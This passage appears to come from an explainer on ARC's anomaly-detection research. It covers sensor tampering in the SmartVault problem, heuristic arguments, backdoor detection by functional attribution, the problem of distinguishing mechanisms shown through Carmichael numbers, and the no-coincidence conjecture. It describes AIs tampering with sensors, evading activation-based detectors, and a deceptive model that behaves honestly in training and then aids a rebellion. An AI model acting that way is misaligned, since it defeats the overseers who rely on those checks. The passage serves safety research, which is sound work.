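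### From one explanation to all the good ones

A single explanation isn't enough, because the best explanation of the trusted clips may include tampering. Even if no trusted clip contains tampering, the predictor may assign it a small probability on some clips, and that probability contributes to the forecasts. Nobody has labelled the parts of the explanation as good or bad.

Christiano's remedy is to consider every explanation that is nearly complete. In the simplest case, there are $N$ separate reasons for the diamond to look safe, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ on the trusted clips. The designers choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that they are confident exceeds the share of all the bad reasons together. A set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" if

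$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k .$$

On a new clip, they calculate how much of the forecast each plausibly good set explains and take the lowest figure. If any set fails to explain the forecast, they treat the clip as suspect.

In a constructed example, the predictor has four reasons for showing a safe diamond:

| Reason | Share on trusted clips | Result with $\varepsilon=0.02\%$ | Result with $\varepsilon=0.005\%$ |
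|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Accepted | Accepted |
| The door keeps the robber out | 9.99% | Accepted | Accepted |
| A net drops on the robber | 0.006% | Flagged | Accepted |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.004% | Flagged | Flagged |

With the larger $\varepsilon$, a set can leave out both the net and the tampering and still be plausibly good, so the test flags a harmless defence. The smaller value avoids this, but designers can use it only if they know that tampering accounts for less than 0.005 per cent. Christiano gives a more extreme case, in which a billion kinds of object permanence each account for a billionth of the forecasts. If $\varepsilon$ is also one in a billion, the test can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. He expects to manage such errors by making $\varepsilon$ smaller, or by having the AI choose plans whose reasons for success are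 distributed as they were in training.

Real explanations won't separate into a neat list, so he proposes "sub-explanations", which keep some of an explanation's mechanisms and ignore others. Choosing a sub-explanation has to resemble choosing terms from a sum. If sub-explanations could exclude individual cases at will, then for any given clip, one of them would leave out that clip and cover almost everything else, so the test would flag every clip.

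### Arguments that are weaker than proofs

Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation. Nobody could expect to prove that a complex simulation of physics keeps diamonds in place, so ARC has tried to formalise something weaker than a proof, called a heuristic argument. Heuristic arguments are based on the presumption of independence, the assumption that quantities are unrelated unless someone has identified a reason they are related.

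The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example, the circuit

$$(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2\wedge x_3),$$

where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If we presume that they are independent, the whole circuit is true $\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$ of the time. The right answer is $\tfrac18$, because both brackets contain $x_2$. Someone who points this out has improved the argument. A proof can't be overturned in this way, but a heuristic argument can give a useful answer before anyone has found every connection.

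The diamond plays a similar role to $x_2$. If two cameras' pictures were unrelated, they would almost never show the same stone from matching angles. An explanation of their agreement has to include something they share, and on the trusted clips that is the diamond. Christiano thought causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method of replacing activations that are irrelevant under a hypothesis, might also provide a usable notion of explanation.

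Heuristic arguments also treat evidence differently from sampling. Suppose you want to know whether numbers below $2^{30}$ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Score each number $+1$ for even and $-1$ for odd, and estimate the average score. You check 1,000 numbers and find 520 even and 480 odd, so the scores add up to 40. If you sample, you assume that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, and your estimate is $40/1{,}000=0.04$. In a heuristic argument, you might instead presume that even and odd are equally likely and that different numbers are independent. The unchecked numbers then contribute zero, and your estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. The example, apart from the counts, which are invented here, comes from *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives his personal view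 of its agenda. He warns that such an estimate could be badly wrong if the presumptions fail. ARC claims that in that case there is a further argument that would correct the estimate.

### An explanation should compete with sampling

Since 2025, ARC has considered an explanation good enough if it helps estimate a network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs does.

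Take a network $M$ with weights $\theta$. Averaging its output over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. (This $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for error and has nothing to do with the share of bad reasons.) ARC wants an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ that reads the weights and an explanation $\pi$, takes about as long as sampling would, and satisfies

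$$\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

The explanation must be no longer than roughly the size of the network. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC can't yet define formally. Loosely, this means it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

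The explanation could satisfy this criterion just by stating the average. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, the context $c$, and choosing $c$ at random after fixing the explanation. The estimator then has to do well on average over all contexts, and a short explanation can't contain a separate answer for each.

Some networks have little structure to exploit, so ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling in every case. ARC expects such an estimator to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. For example, suppose a detector of catastrophic outputs fires only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds on one input in a million, and an explanation shows that they are independent. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million samples in total, and multiplying the results gives a probability of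 $10^{-18}$. Sampling the detector's output directly would take about $10^{18}$ inputs, on average, to see it fire once.

Good estimates of this kind wouldn't reveal whether an AI had fooled the detector. ARC's plan for that is to combine the detector $C$ with an anomaly detector $A$, which outputs 1 if $C$ found nothing wrong for an unusual reason. Training would then minimise the average of

$$\max\{C,\,A\},$$

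which rewards the model for being harmless in the usual way.

#### How far the work has got

By late 2025, ARC had an estimator that was competitive with sampling on a geometric problem about randomly chosen half-spaces. ARC also had a proof sketch for random multilayer perceptrons (networks in which each layer connects fully to the next) and partial results for a two-layer network with a trained second layer.

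In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the full result for random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start with the distribution of the inputs and approximate the distribution of the activations at each layer in turn. They describe each distribution by its cumulants, summary statistics that begin with averages and covariances and go on to correlations among three or more neurons. Using more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth and a sufficiently small error $\varepsilon$, their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling.

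The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the standard ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage was larger for rarer events. ARC has since launched a contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve on these algorithms.

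This is a success by ARC's own criterion, but the weights were random. An untrained network has no usual way of recognising a diamond, so these results don't test whether anyone can find such a mechanism. For trained networks, ARC hopes to build the explanation during training by recording structure as it appears in the weights. This work is at an early stage. ARC couldn't explain the trained network with 432 parameters, and the researcher who wrote the 2026 overview admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

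Anomaly detection has become a lower priority. The 2026 overview lists it as an optional part of the plan, mostly "on the back burner". Its author writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work, though some of his colleagues remain optimistic.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the agenda as two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding explanations of neural networks is tractable. He thinks ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would let developers train models according to the causes of what they observe. ARC has spent little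 time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the harder part.

### Tests with planted mechanisms

Researchers can test anomaly detectors without a full theory of explanation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, introduces four text datasets in which each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The task is to tell real successes from tampering among the examples where every measurement indicates success. This is the diamond problem with language models in place of the predictor. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

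Most other tests use backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model is trained to show when its input contains a trigger. Christiano recommended them because they create two distinct mechanisms for the same kind of output, and the experimenter knows which one is active. He thought recognising a backdoor when it fires would be far easier than finding one while it is inactive.

He also suggested more natural tests. When a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the language model writing the story may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and be portraying a character who doesn't know it. Another proposal puts two sensors in the Game of Life, at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every training example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a glider travelling between them caused both detections (gliders move one cell diagonally every four steps). The detector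 has to flag cases where two separate gliders happen to arrive with the same timing.

#### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, test for a shared mechanism without reading activations. They make a long series of small random changes to the network's weights while keeping it close to its trained state. After each change, they measure how well the altered network still supports the original network's output on each input. If two inputs rely on the same weights, these losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input $x$ is its average correlation with the inputs $z$ in a trusted set $T$:

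$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\text{Corr}(\ell_x,\ell_z),$$

where $\ell_x$ is the series of losses for $x$. A low score means that no trusted input accounts well for the output. The method doesn't need correct answers for the new inputs, or access to the training data.

Keenan and colleagues also explain that it should work because a hidden mechanism that leaves ordinary performance intact should mostly use directions in weight space that ordinary inputs don't depend on. They checked this on a network of about 12,500 parameters. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the loss's sensitivity to weight changes. For images with the trigger, it took 1,605 directions to reach 90 per cent.

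On image classifiers, the researchers gave each defence a rating that combines the fall in the backdoor's success rate with any loss of ordinary accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of dataset and attack, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A version that compared all the test inputs with one another reached 0.97. They chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which wouldn't be possible in practice. When only 0.1 per cent of the training images contained the trigger, the one-at-a-time method scored 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59, neither much better than no defence.

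The results on the language model Gemma 2 2B were stronger. These are AUROC scores, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Trigger for the hidden behaviour | Best detector that reads activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase, after the most training | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The user's occupation, inferred from a biography | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A fixed phrase, in a model with disguised activations | 0.91 | 1.00 |

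An attacker can defeat a detector that reads activations by making abnormal processing look normal to it, and the last row shows some of that effect. Functional attribution wasn't affected, but the researchers had disguised the model against a different kind of detector, so an attacker who knew about functional attribution might do better.

They also tried the method on a quirky model for addition, which answers correctly for Alice and makes a systematic mistake for Bob. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the version that compares all inputs separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly. Mallen and colleagues reported 0.94 for their anomaly detector across the quirky models. The perfect score shows that the model processes the two characters' questions differently, but searching the prompts for the word "Bob" would have separated them just as well. Bob's questions were also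 no harder than the trusted ones.

The method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector. It also depends on people trusting both the outputs on the trusted examples and the mechanism that produced them. When 5 per cent of one trusted set contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

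### Harmless novelty looks anomalous too

Functional attribution also flags images unlike any in the network's training data, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Keenan and colleagues count this as a strength, but it could be a serious problem for the owners of the vault.

Suppose nobody attempts a robbery in the trusted clips. The AI then faces its first robber and stops him with an ingenious defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that appears in none of the clips, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. Christiano considered this a worse problem than the false alarms about rare reasons. He had two partial replies. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable, and in some applications people could examine whatever the detector flags.

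His main reply adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate agree on the trusted clips because both depend on the diamond being there. A novel defence still affects both sensors by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a robber who tampers with them has to control what both show without relying on the diamond.

The revised test therefore requires a sub-explanation to do three things:

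1. It must explain nearly all the agreement between the two sensors on the trusted clips.
2. It must explain each sensor's reading on the new clip separately.
3. Subject to those requirements, it must explain as little as possible of the agreement on the new clip.

For the novel defence, the first requirement already forces the explanation to include the step from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors, and the second adds the step from the defence to the diamond's safety. Together, these steps explain the agreement on the new clip, so the test accepts the defence. For tampering, the explanation can include the robber's effect on each sensor but leave out the connection between them. The agreement is then unexplained, so the test flags the clip.

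The scheme looks plausible for simple explanations, such as those made of cumulants, but ARC set it aside until it had a better account of explanation. A former ARC researcher argued in 2025 that false alarms might be common. If a robber arrives with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI defeats it with its own swarm, it is hard to argue that the diamond stayed put for the usual reason. He suspected that even a slightly unfamiliar drill might trigger a false alarm, but acknowledged that nobody can settle this without a working algorithm.

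He also discussed a later proposal, which relies on tampering being fragile. If you delete half the actions in an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but the sensors will all show that it is gone. If you delete half the actions in a plan to tamper with the sensors, one sensor may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. A predictor could forecast the sensor readings for many partial versions of a plan, and the designers would reject the plan if any version produced contradictory readings.

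A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion partial versions, though a clever search might avoid trying them all. A harder case is an AI that hires someone to tamper with everything, because deleting that one action removes all the tampering and the contradiction never appears. The proposal can also flag an honest plan. If the robber is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI is defending each of them, deleting half of the AI's defences lets the robber tamper with half of the cameras, and the sensors disagree. According to the same critic, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

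### Explanations that contain unexplained facts

Explaining a predictor's forecasts requires facts about the world, and nobody can deduce all of them from the predictor's structure. If the AI can search the web or consult people, its success also depends on what it finds. The 2025 critique argued that explanations of such systems will inevitably contain bare regularities, patterns that the explanation states but doesn't account for.

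Some of these would make the detector useless. Suppose $\pi$ includes the regularity "a diamond on screen in one frame is usually on screen in the next". Footage from a frozen camera satisfies it, so the explanation would cover the theft as well as the ordinary clips.

ARC's 2026 overview replies that we can accept unexplained patterns in the data but not in the model. Reasoning about a model can't tell you how often people ask it for help with homework, so you have to count. The overview argues that relying on such counts is safe because nothing has optimised nature to look good to us, whereas training has optimised the model's weights to look good, and quite possibly to fool us.

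The distinction is sensible, but a predictor's knowledge of the world is in its weights, so someone still has to decide whether a pattern there is a fact the predictor learned about diamonds or a feature of its own computation that needs explaining. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes separating the two as part of the agenda's most ambitious goals.

### When the usual mechanism is already the wrong one

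Applying anomaly detection directly to the reporter would not catch a human simulator. The designers would collect clips on which "the diamond is safe" is the right answer, find the reporter's usual reason for giving that answer, and flag any clip on which it gives the answer for another reason. A human simulator's usual reason is that a viewer of the footage would think the diamond is safe. It gives the same answer for the same reason on the tampered clip, so the detector would not flag that clip.

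Functional attribution would also miss a simulator. It works on backdoors because a network hardly uses the weights behind them on ordinary inputs, but a simulator would use its model of the viewer on every trusted clip.

ARC has a strong reason to explain the predictor's forecast rather than the reporter's answer. The predictor has to account for tampering to forecast the footage, so its own computation differs when there is tampering, however the reporter arrives at its answers. The method also doesn't need a reporter.

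It is less clear what to explain in a language model that answers questions without predicting any footage. Such a model first learns to predict text written by people, who usually write "the diamond is safe" because they believe it. The usual reason for that prediction would then trace back to what people believe, which also determines the simulator's answer.

A deceptive model raises a similar difficulty. Christiano considers a model that predicts honestly in training because it needs to survive, then gives false answers in deployment to help a robot rebellion. He hopes a detector could distinguish the honest answers from the false ones by what makes them vary. In training, the answers vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. In deployment, they vary with its strategy. According to the 2025 critique, however, such a model has acted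 for the same reason throughout, to gain power in the long run. Both descriptions fit the model, but the betrayal is an anomaly only under Christiano's. For a detector to catch it, someone would have to specify how finely to distinguish reasons.

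## Can two mechanisms differ and still be impossible to tell apart?

Even if someone specified exactly which reasons count as different, a detector would still have to determine which one produced the output on a given input, and that may be impossible in practice. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Paul Christiano asked whether, when a model can produce the same output in two clearly distinct ways, some program can always determine which one it used on a particular input without an astronomical amount of computation.

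If two mechanisms can differ and still be impossible to tell apart, even a perfect description of a reference mechanism might be useless for checking. The owners of the SmartVault could know exactly how the predictor comes to forecast a safe-looking diamond, both when the diamond is safe and when a robber has tampered with the camera, and still have no practical way to tell which case produced a given forecast. An honest reporter would have to tell them apart before it could answer, so training couldn't produce one, however well the reward favoured honesty. Christiano argues that interpretability would fail for the same reason, since understanding the model wouldn't help if no practical test existed. A method could then succeed only by using some property of tampering other than its being a different mechanism.

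### Primes and impostors

Christiano's best example of a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number $n$ is prime. It picks a smaller number $a$, called the base, and passes $n$ if

$$a^n\equiv a\pmod n,$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder on division by $n$. Every prime passes. Nearly every composite number (one with smaller factors) fails after a base or two.

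Both 563 and 561 pass with base 2. The number 563 passes because it is prime. Doubling each number from 1 to 562 and taking remainders modulo 563 gives the same numbers in a different order, so their product leaves the same remainder as before. But the doubling also multiplied that product by $2^{562}$, so $2^{562}$ must leave a remainder of 1, and $2^{563}$ a remainder of 2.

The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17. The doubling argument works for each of these primes, so $2^2$, $2^{10}$ and $2^{16}$ leave a remainder of 1 modulo 3, 11 and 17 respectively. The number 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, so $2^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 modulo all three primes, and therefore modulo 561. Both numbers pass the test, but 563 passes because it is prime, while 561 passes because 560 happens to be a multiple of all three exponents.

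Trying more bases doesn't help, because 561 passes with all of them. Composite numbers that do this are called Carmichael numbers, and 561 is the smallest. The mathematics blogger vEnhance notes that there are more than $X^{1/3}$ of them up to $X$ for large $X$. They are still rare compared with primes. Below 10,000 there are 7 Carmichael numbers and 1,229 primes.

Cases that wrongly pass a test can be rare overall but common among the results of a search. For example, someone who defines a prime as a number that passes the Fermat test might ask a computer for a prime between 3 and 10,000 that is one more than a cube. No such prime exists, because $x^3+1$ always has the factor $x+1$. But the computer finds exactly one number that passes with every base, 1,729, which is $12^3+1$ and also 7 × 13 × 19. An AI that searches for plans with good-looking footage could go wrong in the same way. If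 honest success is harder to find than tampering, most of the plans that pass will involve tampering.

### The test that catches 561

A better test looks at how the powers of $a$ reach 1. Modulo a prime, the only numbers whose square is 1 are 1 and −1, because a prime that divides $x^2-1=(x-1)(x+1)$ must divide one of the two brackets. The Miller–Rabin test halves $n-1$ until it gets an odd number, raises the base to that power, and then squares the result repeatedly:

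| Number | Powers of 2 | Remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 563 | $2^{281},\,2^{562}$ | 562, 1 |
| 561 | $2^{35},\,2^{70},\,2^{140},\,2^{280},\,2^{560}$ | 263, 166, 67, 1, 1 |

562 is the same as −1 modulo 563, so 563 passes. Modulo 561, the number 67 squares to 1, since $67^2=4{,}489=8\times561+1$, but 67 is neither 1 nor −1, so 561 can't be prime. The calculation also gives its factors, because 561 divides 66 × 68, and it shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68.

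A composite number can still pass the test with a single base, as 2,047 (23 × 89) does with base 2. According to *Primality Tests*, though, any composite number, including a Carmichael number, passes with a randomly chosen base at most a quarter of the time. The chance that a composite number passes with all of ten random bases is therefore below one in a million.

### Existing and being findable

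Miller–Rabin can distinguish primes from composites that pass the Fermat test, so the Fermat test isn't a true case of indistinguishable mechanisms. Christiano worries about how people found the better test. Even if training had produced a network that runs the Fermat test, and researchers had a full explanation of why numbers pass it, no known general procedure would turn that test and its explanation into Miller–Rabin. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years, and Christiano dates tests that could catch Carmichael numbers to the 1970s. An automatic procedure would have to make that discovery without using any facts about numbers, which he calls a tall order.

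He sees more hope in a test called AKS, which looks almost like Fermat's. It replaces the number $a$ with the expression $a+X$, where $X$ is an unknown, and checks whether

$$(a+X)^n\equiv a^n+X^n\pmod n.$$

For $n=5$, the middle terms of $(1+X)^5$ are $5X$, $10X^2$, $10X^3$ and $5X^4$, whose coefficients are all divisible by 5. For $n=4$, they include $6X^2$, and 6 isn't divisible by 4. A practical version of the test sets $X^r=1$ for some small $r$ to keep the expression short. A general recipe for picking out part of a test and replacing it with something richer might turn the Fermat test into AKS in a few instructions. Christiano thought someone might find such a recipe, but he didn't have one.

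In a reply to his post, a reader pointed out that "distinguishing mechanisms" could mean that there is a fast program that takes an input and reports the mechanism behind the output. It could also mean that there is a fast procedure for producing such a program from the model. People who want to check a network need both the program and the procedure. For primes, the program exists, but no one knows a general procedure that would have found it.

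Christiano didn't think any procedure could work from the model alone, because someone might have scrambled the model's code to hide how it works. He would allow the procedure a hint, provided the hint is no harder to learn than the model was. He argued that a training process that can find a scrambled circuit can also find the key for unscrambling it. According to the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, most cryptographers believe that scrambling can hide everything except a program's inputs and outputs from anyone who has only the finished code and a reasonable amount of time to study it. For this reason, the centre wants to build its explanations during training.

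### How likely is a general test?

Christiano thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. In its favour, every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms he knew of had a known efficient test for telling them apart. But he thought this was weak evidence, partly because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough for others to look for a counterexample. A claim about all possible circuits would also have consequences throughout mathematics, and such claims are usually false.

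Another reason for doubt is that a calculation can depend on hidden structure without revealing it. Suppose ten workers are each suited to some of ten jobs, and a square table has a random number wherever a worker suits a job and zeros elsewhere. If the table's determinant (a standard quantity that computers calculate quickly) isn't zero, each worker can be given a different suitable job, but the calculation doesn't show who should do what.

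563 and 561 may even pass for the same reason. Both meet one condition: $n$ has no repeated prime factor, and for every prime $p$ that divides $n$, $p-1$ divides $n-1$. When $n$ is prime, the only such $p$ is $n$ itself, so the condition holds trivially. In the replies, Christiano said he would like to find a precise sense in which primes and Carmichael numbers share a mechanism but honest and tampered footage don't. Similarly, the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm in a coarse description and two in a finer one.

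Some readers thought that a predictor that can't tell tampering from success merely lacks an ability and shouldn't be called misaligned. Christiano accepts that such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" what happened and couldn't answer honestly. He still wants to rule out such predictors, because a planner could search through actions until the predictor forecast a good outcome, and the chosen plan might disempower humanity without any part of the system representing that it would.

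### Handling tampering without a general test

If no general test exists, the owners could try to make tampering harder than protecting the diamond. Christiano is more hopeful about this than he would be if human engineers faced a superhuman thief alone, because other AI systems could help design and attack the sensors. The sensors also only have to leave enough evidence for a very cautious judge to reject any plan that looks avoidably odd, even if they can't prove that tampering occurred. But he still has the worry from ARC's first report, that people would be defending the sensors against their own most capable systems. It is also unclear what counts as a sensor reading. If it is whatever ends up in a data centre's files, a successful robot rebellion could rewrite the files.

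A less demanding aim is to make the sensors so robust that nobody can fool them by accident. Tampering would then require part of the system to propose actions aimed at it, and that part might have to distinguish tampering from honest work even if the predictor doesn't. Christiano regards this last step as the main obstacle, because a proposer might find successful plans without distinguishing how they succeed. But he couldn't easily turn the primality example into a case of this kind, which suggests that the two problems may be different.

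Developers could also assume that the AI understands its situation, and then check whether it does. They would need a formal definition of knowledge, a method that detects any tampering the AI knows about, and evidence that the AI knows enough. For example, they might monitor how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about what is happening, and stop relying on it if the difficulty grew. Christiano suspects that a predictor with a mechanical understanding of people and cameras couldn't resemble the Fermat test, because "is prime" is more like a fact with little internal structure. He offers this as a vague illustration, and it depends on the definition of knowledge that he and his colleagues left out of their original report.

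### Does every striking regularity have an explanation?

A test can tell two mechanisms apart only if there is some difference to find, so it matters whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always happen for a reason. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) illustrates this no-coincidence principle with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Large even numbers can usually be written as such a sum in many ways, so an exception would be an outrageous coincidence. If there were a reason for an exception, mathematicians would probably have found it by now, so they believe the conjecture without a proof.

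Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), restates the principle for circuits: if a circuit behaves surprisingly, a short deductive argument explains why. In 2025 he published a formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. This version concerns reversible circuits, which take strings of $3n$ bits to strings of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. The surprising property is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

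Take $n=10$. If a circuit shuffled strings at random, each of the 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros would have about one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that does too. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}=e^{-1024}\approx 10^{-445}.$$

Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns the final zeros into ones.

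The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short hint. Every circuit with the surprising property has some hint that makes the program accept, while 99 per cent of random circuits have none. If the conjecture is true, no circuit has this property by pure luck. Any circuit that has it contains some structure that a person could point out and a program could recognise.

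The checker is allowed to make mistakes. A circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest has roughly a 37 per cent chance of having the property. The checker must accept every such circuit that has the property, so it will probably have to accept the ones that don't. If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that if every "yes" answer to a problem has a short proof, so does every "no". ARC and most complexity theorists think that is false.

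A trained network's accuracy is far too high to be luck, so the Alignment Research Center hopes that it too has an explanation. But the conjecture is only that a hint exists, which is not enough to give a test for telling mechanisms apart. The factors of 561, for example, are a perfect hint, because anyone who has them can verify at once that 561 is not prime, but someone still has to find them.

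#### What critics say

Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. In *refuting NCP*, awestover expects the principle to hold for many compressible systems for "dumb reasons", but not in general. A commenter on Neyman's post argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, some simple program will stop after exactly 100 steps, and nobody should expect a reason.

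Defenders reply that such cases aren't surprising enough to count. Ten bits can pick out one case from about a thousand, and if the behaviour should occur in 1 per cent of cases, about ten occurrences among that thousand need no explanation. The circuit property, by contrast, is so improbable that chance shouldn't produce it in any circuit of practical size. An ARC researcher also reported that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. That is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to see.

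A discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher's critique, raises a problem that would remain even if the conjecture were true. An explanation has limited capacity. Training uses a network's capacity for whatever improves its performance, but an explanation would have to cover scheming reliably even where scheming doesn't affect performance, while leaving out other things that don't matter. The critic saw no way to ensure this.

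#### Work since 2025

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, even a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. This could make the conjecture easier to refute, because a counterexample to a strong form would count against the weakened form or the assumption.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) took a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. This version needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, as a random circuit's are. The paper showed that very wide, deep networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function fails because it is never negative, so its average is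 above zero. With ReLU, two inputs with no correlation at one layer have a correlation of $1/\pi\approx0.32$ at the next, and the correlation approaches 1 as depth increases. Subtracting ReLU's average, about 0.4, from its output fixes this.

For these networks, they propose a new surprising property, which is that no input in a chosen set produces an all-negative output. They think that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect some inside AI models. Their proof uses an approximation that ignores some small effects, and for most activation functions it requires the width to grow exponentially with depth. The weights are also random, so the result doesn't show whether a trained network's behaviour has an explanation.

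The Alignment Research Center thinks that the conjecture, even if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out the absurdly small chance that some circuit has the property by luck. Someone could still find a convincing checking program, but the center's 2026 overview describes no settled way to write down the structure that such a program would look for. The overview's best guess is that the hint should be some form of compression. The game-playing network AlphaZero, for instance, learned without a training set, so the rules of its games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce all its weights. Running that short description means repeating all of the training, so the overview suggests adding longer descriptions that take less time to run. It calls many of these ideas half-baked, and says that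 continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".
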